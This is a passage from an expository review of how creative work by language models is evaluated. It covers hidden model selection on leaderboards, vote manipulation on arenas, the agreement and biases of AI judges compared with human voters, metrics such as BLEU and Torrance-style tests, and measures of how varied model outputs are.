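Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, propose that a site ask the developer how many versions it tested and for a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results. The site would then publish a curve showing how many hidden versions the developer could have tested without undermining its lead, depending on how closely the versions' scores were related. Similar versions inflate the best score less because they tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. This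 effect matters most for benchmarks with fixed questions. On Arena, versions get different requests and voters, so their luck is probably more independent.

A top score can be inflated even without secret testing, because when many models compete, the winner is likely to have had some good luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks, ranking the models again on each set and comparing the winner's score with its score on the full set. The winners' scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

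Bhat and colleagues' benchmark was new and used models already on the market, so developers could not have picked versions that did well on it. But DeepSeek Chat's strength of 0.18 is probably a little too high. The expected error would be greatest, at about 0.09, if all 16 models were equally good.

### Recognisable styles and rigged votes

Hiding the models' names only works if voters can't recognise the models by their writing. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know the phrases it often uses, and could still recognise them when each idea is limited to one sentence with no distinctive layout. Organisers could test this by asking voters to guess which model wrote each idea. With 16 models, random guesses would be right about 6% of the time, so a much higher rate would show that voters can recognise some of the models.

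A voter who recognises a model can favour it out of loyalty or for money. Close rankings are the most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes could change Chatbot Arena's leader. A 2025 conference paper by Rui Min and colleagues describes how rigged votes could raise a model's rank there.

Sites try to prevent this by making models harder to identify and by limiting how much one person can influence the result. Arena removes votes from conversations where a user tries to learn a model's name, less than 4% of the total. It also limits how many votes it counts on the most frequently repeated requests, which removes about another 10%. When its video ranking began, the site revealed the models' names after two votes on a pair, so Arena counted only the votes cast before the names appeared.

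Scale AI allows each verified user one account and doesn't share the votes behind its ranking with outsiders. About 95% of its votes come from people who have cast fewer than 20. Withholding the votes makes it harder for developers to train on the data but also keeps independent researchers from checking the results.

A recruited panel offers some protection against biased voters. A typical volunteer in the advertising benchmark saw each model about twice, and each model appeared in about 1,376 comparisons. A volunteer who always voted for a favourite model would change about one result, because that model would have won roughly half of them anyway. It would take about 14 such volunteers to raise a model's average win rate by one percentage point.

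## AI judges compared with human votes

Bhat and colleagues spent four weeks collecting votes from hundreds of volunteers. An AI judge could compare the same pairs without recruiting, and organisers could collect so many verdicts that sample size would hardly matter. But the judge is only useful if its choices match those of the people it replaces.

### How an AI judge votes

For their own test of AI judges, Bhat and colleagues used this procedure:

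1. Give the judge written instructions and two anonymous outputs for the same brief, and ask which is better.
2. Ask again with the order of the outputs reversed.
3. Count a win if the judge picks the same output both times, and a tie if its answers conflict.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the results, as with human votes.

The second pass swaps the order of the outputs to deal with order effects. Suppose a judge has a real preference in 70 of 100 pairs and picks whichever output comes first in the other 30. After one pass, those 30 answers look like ordinary votes, but after the second they become ties, which leaves 70 decided comparisons that depend on content.

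Swapping the order in which a judge sees two responses can't remove a bias that depends on the text itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several documented biases of this kind, including preferences for long answers, certain emotional tones and the judge's own writing. The last is hard to measure because the judge's own text may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Human votes on the same pairs help separate bias from quality, since a judge that rates its own outputs far higher than people do is probably biased.

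### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

An AI judge can agree with people on most pairs and still rank the models differently. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of ideas from models A and B and prefer A's idea in 55, and a judge agrees with them on 80 of the pairs. If 10 of its 20 errors favour each model, it also gives A 55 wins. If all 20 favour B, it gives A only 35.

If people preferred model A in 55 of 100 pairs, a judge that picked A in 55 pairs chosen at random would match A's human win rate exactly but agree with people on only about half the pairs.

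An agency needs a judge that agrees with people on single pairs if it wants help choosing between two ideas, or one that ranks models as people do if it wants to choose a model. Many studies measure only one of these kinds of agreement, so a good result on one shouldn't be taken as evidence for the other.

### Three judges on the advertising ideas

Bhat and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same 11,012 pairs that people had judged. Each model judged every pair twice under each of three sets of instructions, giving almost 200,000 answers in total. The first set, based on a template by agency strategists, favoured a single clear idea. The second rewarded surprise. The third came from EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark, and balanced creativity with craft.

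The table shows the rank correlation (ρ) between the judges' rankings and the human ones. Each range covers the three sets of instructions.

| Judge | *Insights* | *Ideas* | *Wild Ideas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31–0.33 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.60–0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17–0.52 | 0.33–0.43 | 0.41–0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04–0.14 | 0.24–0.32 | 0.27–0.34 |

The 27 correlations between AI judges and human votes range from 0.041 to 0.629 and average 0.34. All three judges agreed most with people on *Wild Ideas*. Changing the judges' instructions sometimes affected agreement a lot, as with GPT-4o on *Insights*, and sometimes hardly at all.

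The AI judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues think o3 benefits when judges are told to reward clarity and structure. But the rankings stayed broadly similar when the instructions were to reward surprise instead, so the preference may come from the judges themselves. Bias towards models from the same company can't fully explain it, because Anthropic's and Google's models often favoured o3 as well.

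Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges are at most a coarse filter and that nobody should use them to select or rank models. This advice is sensible, but the correlations support it less than they seem to.

### How noise limits the correlation

Each human ranking for one type of brief uses about a third of the votes, so the standard error of each model's strength is about 0.09. Even a perfect judge can't predict the chance errors in such a ranking, which limits how closely its scores can correlate with the ranking.

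To estimate the limit, we need the reliability of the human strengths, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between models. Suppose the 16 fitted strengths for one type of brief have a standard deviation of 0.12:

reliability = (0.12² − 0.09²) / 0.12² = 0.44

highest expected correlation = √0.44 = 0.66

A judge that knew every model's true strength would therefore correlate with the human ranking at only about 0.66. A second panel of professionals, equally large and noisy, would correlate with it at about 0.44. Compared with these figures, the judges' average of 0.34 isn't bad. Claude's results on *Wild Ideas* are close to the maximum, but Gemini's results on *Insights* are still poor.

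The limit depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 0.12. It would be 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 0.80 with one of 0.15. The true limit is also probably a little higher than the formula gives, because the judges read the same outputs as the voters and would tend to mark down the same dull ideas.

The small number of models also adds uncertainty. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five of the 27 correlations do, four of them for *Wild Ideas*. If the average correlation of 0.34 came from a single comparison of two rankings, its confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.7.

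The test therefore can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the judges. Bhat and colleagues could find out from the votes they already have by splitting the voters into two random halves, ranking the models separately from each half, and comparing the two human rankings with each other and with the judge's. Under the assumptions above, the two human rankings would correlate at only about 0.28.

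### Newer judges on advertisements in chatbot answers

In *LLMAdBench*, the study of where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, Ai and colleagues tested eight newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each pair and question, the judge had to predict whether a person had chosen the first version, the second or a tie. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The judges were right 44% to 48% of the time when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 46% to 50% when it didn't.

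Ai and colleagues also asked the judges again with the two versions swapped. On average, the judges gave inconsistent answers in 31.4% of comparisons, and even the most consistent judge gave them in 24.4%. Under Bhat and colleagues' procedure, those comparisons would mostly become ties.

Each pair had only one human judge per condition, so personal taste limits how accurate any prediction can be. But these AI judges fell short of that limit. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on some of the human choices and tested it on conversations it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.5% with the label and from 36.5% to 55.8% without it, higher than all eight larger judges in both conditions.

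Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain why the judges' rankings differed from people's in this study. When Ai and colleagues split that data at random, the scores for the four advertisement positions were almost the same in both halves, with a reliability of about 0.97 for overall preference. People's favourite position changed with the label, but seven of the eight judges preferred the advertisement after the answer in both cases.

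The AI judges also exaggerated people's preference for the end position. With a label, Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position a score of 0.846 out of 1, compared with 0.364 from people. An agency that looked only at the ranking would think the judge was right here, but one that used the scores to predict how many readers would object to another position would be badly wrong.

A majority vote of the eight judges still did worse than the small trained model. Pooling the judges' votes cancels out errors that differ from judge to judge, but not a preference they share.

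Advertising ideas may be harder or easier to judge than ad placement. Still, the results make it unlikely that Bhat and colleagues found weak correlations only because they used models from 2024 and 2025.

### Stories and the benefits of training

Training also helped with fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt. A story counted as preferred if it had clearly more upvotes than the other and was posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect votes. The test set had 2,480 pairs, balanced so that the longer story was preferred in half of them.

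The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story that human voters preferred in 73% of pairs. Two small models scored below 60%. After training on 43,827 other pairs, small models reached 78%.

Unexpectedly, a model that learned to write out its reasoning before choosing scored 72%, lower than similar models that simply chose. Reasoning helps with maths because each step can be checked, but a judge of fiction can write a plausible argument for either story.

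The 73% probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar numbers of upvotes. Many pairs in the advertising benchmark will be much closer than the pairs they kept. Upvotes also depend on things like humour and the author's reputation, so some of the judges' disagreements with the votes may not be mistakes about quality.

The trained models did less well outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained models chose the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers then compared the two without being told which was which, and preferred the story the model had chosen as best 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage, given that they were comparing the best and worst of 64 stories. The model scored close to chance on four of five other tests of writing quality, which mostly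 involve edited AI text, and 67% on the fifth.

Training therefore seems to teach a judge one audience's taste in one kind of text. To train a judge for advertising, organisers would need votes from advertising professionals and would have to test the judge on new brands and models. Bhat and colleagues collected only a quarter as many votes as Fein and colleagues had training pairs.

### What written criteria leave out

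An untrained judge relies on its instructions, which may not be able to describe everything people like. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much written criteria leave out. They used AI to find criteria that predicted people's choices, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, and had an AI judge score each text on them. They then compared predictions from the criteria with those of a model that had also learned directly from the texts and votes.

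In predicting upvotes on Reddit stories, the best set of criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time. The model that had also learned from the texts did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria achieved 16.5 of the model's 29.2 percentage points above chance, or 57%. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the success rate from 60.7% to 66.5%, by which point it had almost levelled off.

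The share was about 85% for jokes, and there was no gap for lists of the best stories. Editors who choose stories for a list may have reasons they could write down, which may not be true of thousands of readers who vote by clicking an arrow. Votes by advertising professionals could fall anywhere between these two cases, because the voters are experts but had no criteria to follow.

The 57% is a rough estimate. The trained model may have learned features that predict upvotes without making a story better, such as a popular genre, and its lead shrank as Spangher and colleagues controlled for more of them. Even so, an agency shouldn't expect a longer rubric to make its AI judge choose as an art director would.

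People also use information about an idea's context. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and six small or older AI models rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The average AI rating correlated at 0.50 with the average human rating. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

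In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues showed 1,195 people descriptions of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about, for example, the product's brand or how fashionable it was. The sentences about brand and fashion both led people to rate a product as more creative, but they hardly changed the AI ratings.

This difference may matter less for head-to-head votes on advertising ideas, because both ideas in a pair are for the same brand and its prestige can't favour either one. A judge that ignores a famous name also has an advantage when a manager wants to know whether the idea itself is good. It would be more worrying if AI judges also overlooked whether an idea suits the brand, but the experiment didn't test that.

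### Consistency without agreement

WPP, one of the world's largest advertising groups, has published the most favourable account of AI judging in advertising. WPP Research's *Evaluating the creativity of AI systems* describes a system that scores a campaign idea in 15 to 25 seconds. It scores each idea alone, which avoids order effects. To choose the underlying model, WPP compared each candidate's scores for 20 campaign ideas with the scores creative professionals had agreed on. On a scale from 0 to 12, the average error was 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5, 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 for Gemini 3.

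The scores were also repeatable. WPP Research's *Creativity evaluation pod* reports a standard deviation of about 0.21 points when the system scored each of five ideas three times. Few human judges could be that consistent, and this consistency makes the system useful for checking whether a revised idea has moved in the intended direction on WPP's criteria.

But neither figure shows that the system ranks ideas the way the professionals do. If the 20 human scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, a system that gave every idea the average score would also have an average error of about 0.7, and it would be perfectly repeatable, yet it couldn't rank the ideas at all. WPP could show how well the rankings agree by publishing the rank correlation between the system's scores and the professionals' for the 20 ideas, and preferably for a new set too, since it chose Gemini 3 for doing best on these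 20.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that on some criteria, AI scores for scientific proposals were close to the average human score but didn't rank the proposals in the same order as people did. GPT-4.1, the AI judge whose rankings agreed most with the human panel's, had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the panel, compared with 0.61 for individual human reviewers.

An AI judge can be consistent in head-to-head comparisons and still disagree with people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge's preferences on creative quality stayed the same in 83% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, but matched those of a human reviewer, who could also choose a tie, in only 40%. With only 30 pairs, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The same judge agreed with people on instruction-following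 in 63% of pairs.

AI judges can agree with each other and still disagree with human voters. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared five recent models as judges of creative responses and found that any two gave opposite preferences on quality in at most 8.4% of comparisons. This suggests that the choice among these judges matters little, but they may have learned similar tastes from similar data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable answers that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

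WPP also used its system to rank five entrants on briefs for 14 brands. One entrant was Creative Brain, WPP's system for producing ideas, which runs on Gemini 3. On the WPP score, it finished 720 points ahead of Gemini 3 alone, which on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning about 98% of the time. Gemini 3 was also the judge, so some of the lead could come from a bias toward ideas from a system built on the same model, although GPT-5 came first when WPP combined four sets of criteria.

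Only one of those four sets used scores from WPP's professionals as examples. Gemini produced the example scores for the other three, two of which used Reddit stories as examples. The combined ranking therefore largely reflects Gemini's standards.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. WPP decided each contest by comparing two scores, so a lead of a tenth of a point counted as a full win. With a judge this repeatable, a slight but steady preference can produce many wins, even if people might find the two sets of campaigns almost equally good.

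### Comparing outputs with a checklist

*Ekphrasis*, a benchmark in which 14 language models describe ideas for images, provides the best evidence that a judge can improve without training. For *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 400 briefs, including 100 on practical design problems such as commercial communication. The judge compares two ideas for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty separately, using a checklist for each.

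A judge that sees only two ideas has trouble assessing novelty because it can't tell whether other models often produce the same ones. For a brief about time pressure, a picture of an hourglass may seem creative even if half the answers use one. Luo and colleagues therefore collect 36 answers to the same brief from the 12 models not being compared, group the recurring concepts and images, and turn the most common into checklist items. The judge then marks whether each idea repeats, transforms or avoids them.

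On 235 pairs, this judge agreed with the majority of human annotators about novelty 76.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% with a generic checklist. The gain of 21 percentage points is far larger than chance would explain. It also fits the way people judge advertising, since an experienced creative director has seen images like the hourglass hundreds of times.

The checklists didn't remove the usual biases. The judge still favoured the first output by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the quality it was judging, and the longer description won 67% of decided comparisons on expressiveness. These errors largely cancelled out in the ranking, which correlated at 0.97 or higher with the ranking from swapped pairs, but a length bias wouldn't cancel out if one model always wrote more. Two other AI judges produced rankings that correlated with the main one at 0.52 to 0.79, so the choice of judge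 still affected the ranking.

Luo and colleagues also had an image generator turn some of the descriptions into pictures, removed pictures that didn't match the text, and asked people to compare the rest. People's preferences matched the AI judge's ranking of the models in 142 of 147 decided pairs. Agreement is easier to reach when models are far apart, so this result doesn't show that the method could separate models as close as those in the advertising benchmark.

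An agency could use the same idea at little expense. Before judging campaign ideas for IKEA, it could ask a dozen models for ideas, list the recurring themes and give the list to the judge.

### Judges from late 2026

Stronger models appear to be better judges of ideas, at least in science. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The correlation with the experts was lower for weaker models, falling to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

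The study cites this as support for using GPT-6 Astra as a judge. It is a good result, but a judge could do better than match the agreement between experts. If each expert's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a judge whose scores matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with each expert at √0.57, or about 0.75.

Other recent results vary with the task. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with people in about 72% of comparisons about which of two research proposals was more original. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of human-written stories using Kendall's τ, which, like ρ, runs from −1 to 1. The τ was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

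A research proposal gives an AI judge more to assess than a one-sentence campaign idea, because the judge can compare the proposal's claims with its knowledge of the field. Surprise depends on what a reader expects, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read may predict that poorly. AI judges have probably become better at judging advertising ideas since Bhat and colleagues' test, but none of these studies tested the latest models on that task.

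### Screening ideas

A judge that is too inaccurate to choose a winner can still remove weak ideas. Suppose a team has 20 ideas and a judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the team's, as in Lyu and colleagues' study. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the idea the team would like best will survive about 85% of the time when the judge discards half, but it will be the judge's top choice only about 20% of the time.

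Screening works better when the team trusts only large differences in the judge's scores. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), five people judged which advertisement in each of 100 AI-written pairs was more likely to get a click. A specially trained AI judge agreed with the majority on 92% of pairs, and on 96% of those where its scores were far apart. People agreed fairly well with one another on these pairs, so the judge would probably match them less often on advertising ideas with subtler differences.

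AI judges are also suitable for checking whether an output follows the brief. They can flag an idea that breaks the word limit or names the wrong brand, and a person can quickly confirm the fault. Letting a judge discard the strangest ideas is riskier, because an excellent campaign might be among them.

### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on an AI judge, organisers need to compare its verdicts with the votes of people who haven't seen them, on a sample of pairs. If people see the verdicts first, the comparison partly measures how persuasive the judge is. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports that a reviewer of AI-made video advertisements marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when AI findings were on the screen, but in only 19% of the same scenes about two weeks later, when the findings were hidden.

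At least two people should vote on each pair, so that organisers can check whether the AI judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. With 200 pairs and a true agreement rate of 70%, the measured rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Organisers should choose the pairs at random from the kind of work they plan to judge, without leaving out close ones.

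Checking a judge's rankings takes more votes. Organisers need to compare each model's win rate according to the judge with its win rate according to people, because a bias towards one model, such as the judges' bias towards o3, can go unnoticed when overall agreement is good. If the judge and a voter disagree on 30% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point bias for or against a model requires about 230 comparisons involving that model. For 16 models, that is about 1,800 pairs, a sixth of what Bhat and colleagues collected.

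Organisers can also combine AI and human verdicts. The AI judge compares every pair, people vote on a random sample of those pairs, and a formula uses their votes to correct the judge's errors. With the best weighting, a judge that agrees with voters on 73% of pairs would reduce the number of human votes needed by about a fifth, while one that agrees on 60% would reduce it by only 4%. These figures assume unlimited AI verdicts and two evenly matched models, and organisers have to re-estimate the correction whenever the judge or the models change.

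## Automatic metrics and the variety that votes miss

Researchers had automatic substitutes for human voters long before AI judges. Some count the words an output shares with a reference text, while others borrow scales from psychologists' tests of creativity. Neither kind works well for advertising ideas. But programs can also measure how much a model's ideas differ from one another, which a vote on two outputs leaves out.

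### Counting shared words

BLEU, introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, calculates the share of an output's words that also appear in a human-written reference text. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, then combines the four shares and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries, mostly calculates how much of the reference appears in the output.

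Suppose the reference is a copywriter's slogan for IKEA, "A home that grows with you".

| Output | Words found in the reference | Two-word sequences found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Furniture for every version of your life" | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| "A home that shrinks with you" | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |

The first output is a good slogan that means much the same as the reference, yet it scores zero. The second is absurd but scores well. Extra references help with translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but no list of references could cover every good slogan.

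BLEU and ROUGE are now mainly of historical interest for judging creative work. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the simpler task of deciding whether two outputs give essentially the same answer, but their scores diverged from human judgement even there.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

The psychologist E. Paul Torrance published his tests of creative thinking in 1966. Tests in this tradition measure fluency (how many ideas a person has), flexibility (how many different kinds), originality (how unusual they are) and elaboration (how much detail they contain). Bhat and colleagues gave their 16 models four tasks of this type, with 20 questions each, to see whether the results would predict the professionals' votes. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5.

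The table shows how well the originality scores correlated with the professionals' ranking. The last column is an estimate of the same correlation without GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Task | Example | All 16 models | Without GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse and improvement | Uses for a bicycle inner tube | 0.328 | 0.18 |
| Implications | What if everyone had a visible "patience meter"? | 0.125 | −0.06 |
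| Stories | "The city that dreamed" | 0.199 | 0.03 |
| Practical problems | Reducing noise in a block of flats | 0.323 | 0.18 |

With only 16 models, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a fairly strong relationship either. Much of the small positive correlation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest originality score on all four tasks and also came last with the professionals. The tests could pick out an obsolete model, but they were little help in ranking the other 15.

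The other scales did no better. On the second task, the correlation was −0.077 for flexibility and 0.002 for elaboration, and on stories it was −0.099 for elaboration. Scores on several scales were also at or near the maximum. All 16 models got full marks for fluency on every question in the first task, because nine ideas were enough for a 5 and the models were asked for as many as possible. Most models also scored close to 5 for elaboration in their stories.

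An AI judge gave all these scores, which may partly explain the weak correlations. GPT-4o gave OpenAI's o3 the highest originality score on three of the four tasks. AI judges had also ranked o3's advertising ideas higher than the professionals did. When Claude 4 Sonnet scored the first task instead, seven models got a 4 for originality on all 20 questions, so the scores couldn't separate them.

Human scores on the same answers would show whether the problem is in the test or the judge. A test made for advertising might also work better than a general one. In *Leveraging Large Models to Evaluate Novel Content*, Hou, Kovashka and Li (2025) collected human judgements of how atypical and how original visual advertisements were, and compared AI models' judgements with them.

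### Measuring variety

A vote compares one output from each model, so win rates don't show when a model gives an agency the same idea in ten different wordings.

A benchmark that scores each output separately doesn't measure variety, even if it collects many outputs. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to rate the originality of each output on open-ended tasks, then averages the ratings. A model that wrote the same original story ten times could score as well as one that wrote ten different original stories.

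Bhat and colleagues measured variety directly. They had each model answer every brief ten times and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A model's variety on a brief is the average distance between its outputs:

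distance = 1 − cosine similarity

variety = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of the distances between all pairs

Here N is the number of outputs. Ten outputs make 45 pairs.

Suppose a model gives three campaign ideas for IKEA. The first is about the furniture people keep after a break-up, the second is about what flatmates leave behind when they move out, and the third is to refurnish hospital waiting rooms. If the distance is 0.15 between the first two, 0.40 between the first and third, and 0.35 between the second and third, the model's variety is their average, 0.30. If the third idea were another version of the break-up campaign, the average would be much lower.

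Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most varied models on all three types of brief. Claude also did well in the votes on campaign ideas, but Gemini ranked low. Llama 3.1 405B was in the professionals' top three for campaign ideas but was one of the most repetitive models. Variety and win rate therefore seem to measure different things.

Bhat and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' answers to the same brief. Mistral Large's answers were fairly similar to each other but consistently far from those of other models, so adding it to a group of models could bring in new ideas. Different models' answers were much further apart when the brief asked for wild ideas than when it asked for ordinary campaign ideas.

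### One good idea or ten different ones

Suppose model A wins 60% of single comparisons with model B. If the quality of each model's ideas follows a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, the difference between two randomly chosen ideas has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single idea. A's average lead is therefore:

0.253 × √2 = 0.36 standard deviations

The figure 0.253 is the point on a standard bell curve below which 60% of values fall.

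Now suppose that A gives the same idea every time an agency asks, while B gives ten independent ideas. On average, the best of B's ten is 1.54 standard deviations above B's mean and 1.18 above A's. B's best idea would beat A's only idea about 85% of the time, even though A would win the benchmark.

This advantage depends on someone recognising the best idea. An art director who picked one of B's ten at random would get an idea 0.36 standard deviations worse than A's on average. If the art director's opinion of the ideas correlates at r with their quality as voters see it, the chosen idea will average 1.54 × r standard deviations above B's mean. B's set is the better choice if r is above 0.23. With an r of 0.5, B's chosen idea would be 0.41 standard deviations better than A's on average.

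The ten ideas also need to be reasonably independent. If their quality has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they share a theme, the best of ten averages only 1.09 above the mean, which is still well ahead of A. Most real models repeat some ideas and vary others, so they fall between these two extremes.

An agency also has to be willing to read all ten. Zhang and colleagues include this in a score they call utility. They assume that after each output, a user asks for another with probability p, and that an output is worth nothing if it repeats an earlier one:

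utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × the sum of p^(i − 1) × qᵢ

Here k is the number of outputs, and qᵢ is the quality of output i if it is new and zero if it isn't. Suppose one model repeats an idea of quality 8, while another gives ten different ideas of quality 5. For a user who stops after one output, p is 0, so the first model's utility is 8 and the second's is 5. At a p of 0.8, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the first model's utility falls to 1.8 and the second's stays at 5. The two models have equal utility when p is about 0.375.

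### How alike models' outputs are

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues had 20 models answer each of 1,100 requests ten times. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with new character names but the same plot would not count as a second answer. They trained a small model to make this judgement, and it agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix.

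On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Small models often gave more. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7. But its utility was only 2.8 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4o's 3.3, so many of its different answers can't have been very good.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the closest matches were in marketing copy. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

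These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. Typical similarity was about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas to the same request. Much of the similarity therefore comes from sharing a subject. The figures of 0.71 to 0.82 for different models are not far above the same-request baseline, so on their own they are fairly weak evidence that models share ideas.

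Schaeffer and colleagues found real repetition. Pairs of answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. The researchers also confirmed that most of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, and a group of people might often choose the river too, because it is a very old metaphor.

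Collecting human answers for comparison can be hard. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but didn't use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 23 models to 390 prompts in 13 languages with human answers to the same prompts, which volunteers had already written for a public dataset.

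| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

This is better evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have affected the comparison. But when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers hardly changed. A measure of shared four-character sequences, which doesn't use embeddings, also showed this gap in every language. The researchers didn't repeat either check for answers from different models. Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models'.

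The prompts weren't advertising briefs, and one person asked ten times might repeat themselves as much as a model does. For an agency, the more useful comparison is between the first two rows, where switching to another model adds more variety than asking the same one again.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests are more alike than people's. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that the variety each additional essay adds to a collection falls faster for essays by a model than for human essays.

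### Getting more variety from one model

Asking for originality doesn't reliably produce more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five versions increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest versions, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain the increase.

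Zhang and colleagues got more variety by keeping earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one each time. Three leading models then gave about as many different answers as a group of eight people. All eight were co-authors from the same institution, so a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers.

Bhat and colleagues measured variety across independent answers, which is a fair test of what different agencies would get if they each asked once. This method may underestimate the variety one agency would get by asking for ten ideas in a single conversation. A benchmark could measure both kinds of variety.

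### Different is not better

Varied ideas are no use to an agency if they are all bad. Davey and colleagues found that some of the smallest models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque because their answers broke down into incoherent text. Bhat and colleagues also warn that a high distance indicates "diversity, not utility".

The average distance between responses also doesn't show how many different ideas a model gave. Suppose a model gives two ideas five times each, with a distance of 0.5 between the ideas and 0 between repeats. Of the 45 pairs of responses, 25 combine the two ideas, so the average distance is 25 × 0.5 / 45, or about 0.28. Ten different ideas, each 0.28 from the others, would have the same average. Different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data are typically about 0.28 apart, so two repeated ideas could look as varied as ten different ones.

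Distances from different embedding models aren't directly comparable either. Bhat and colleagues used a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues, so a threshold of 0.8 from one study isn't valid for the other. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting human judgements of similarity and then checking which automatic measure matches them best.

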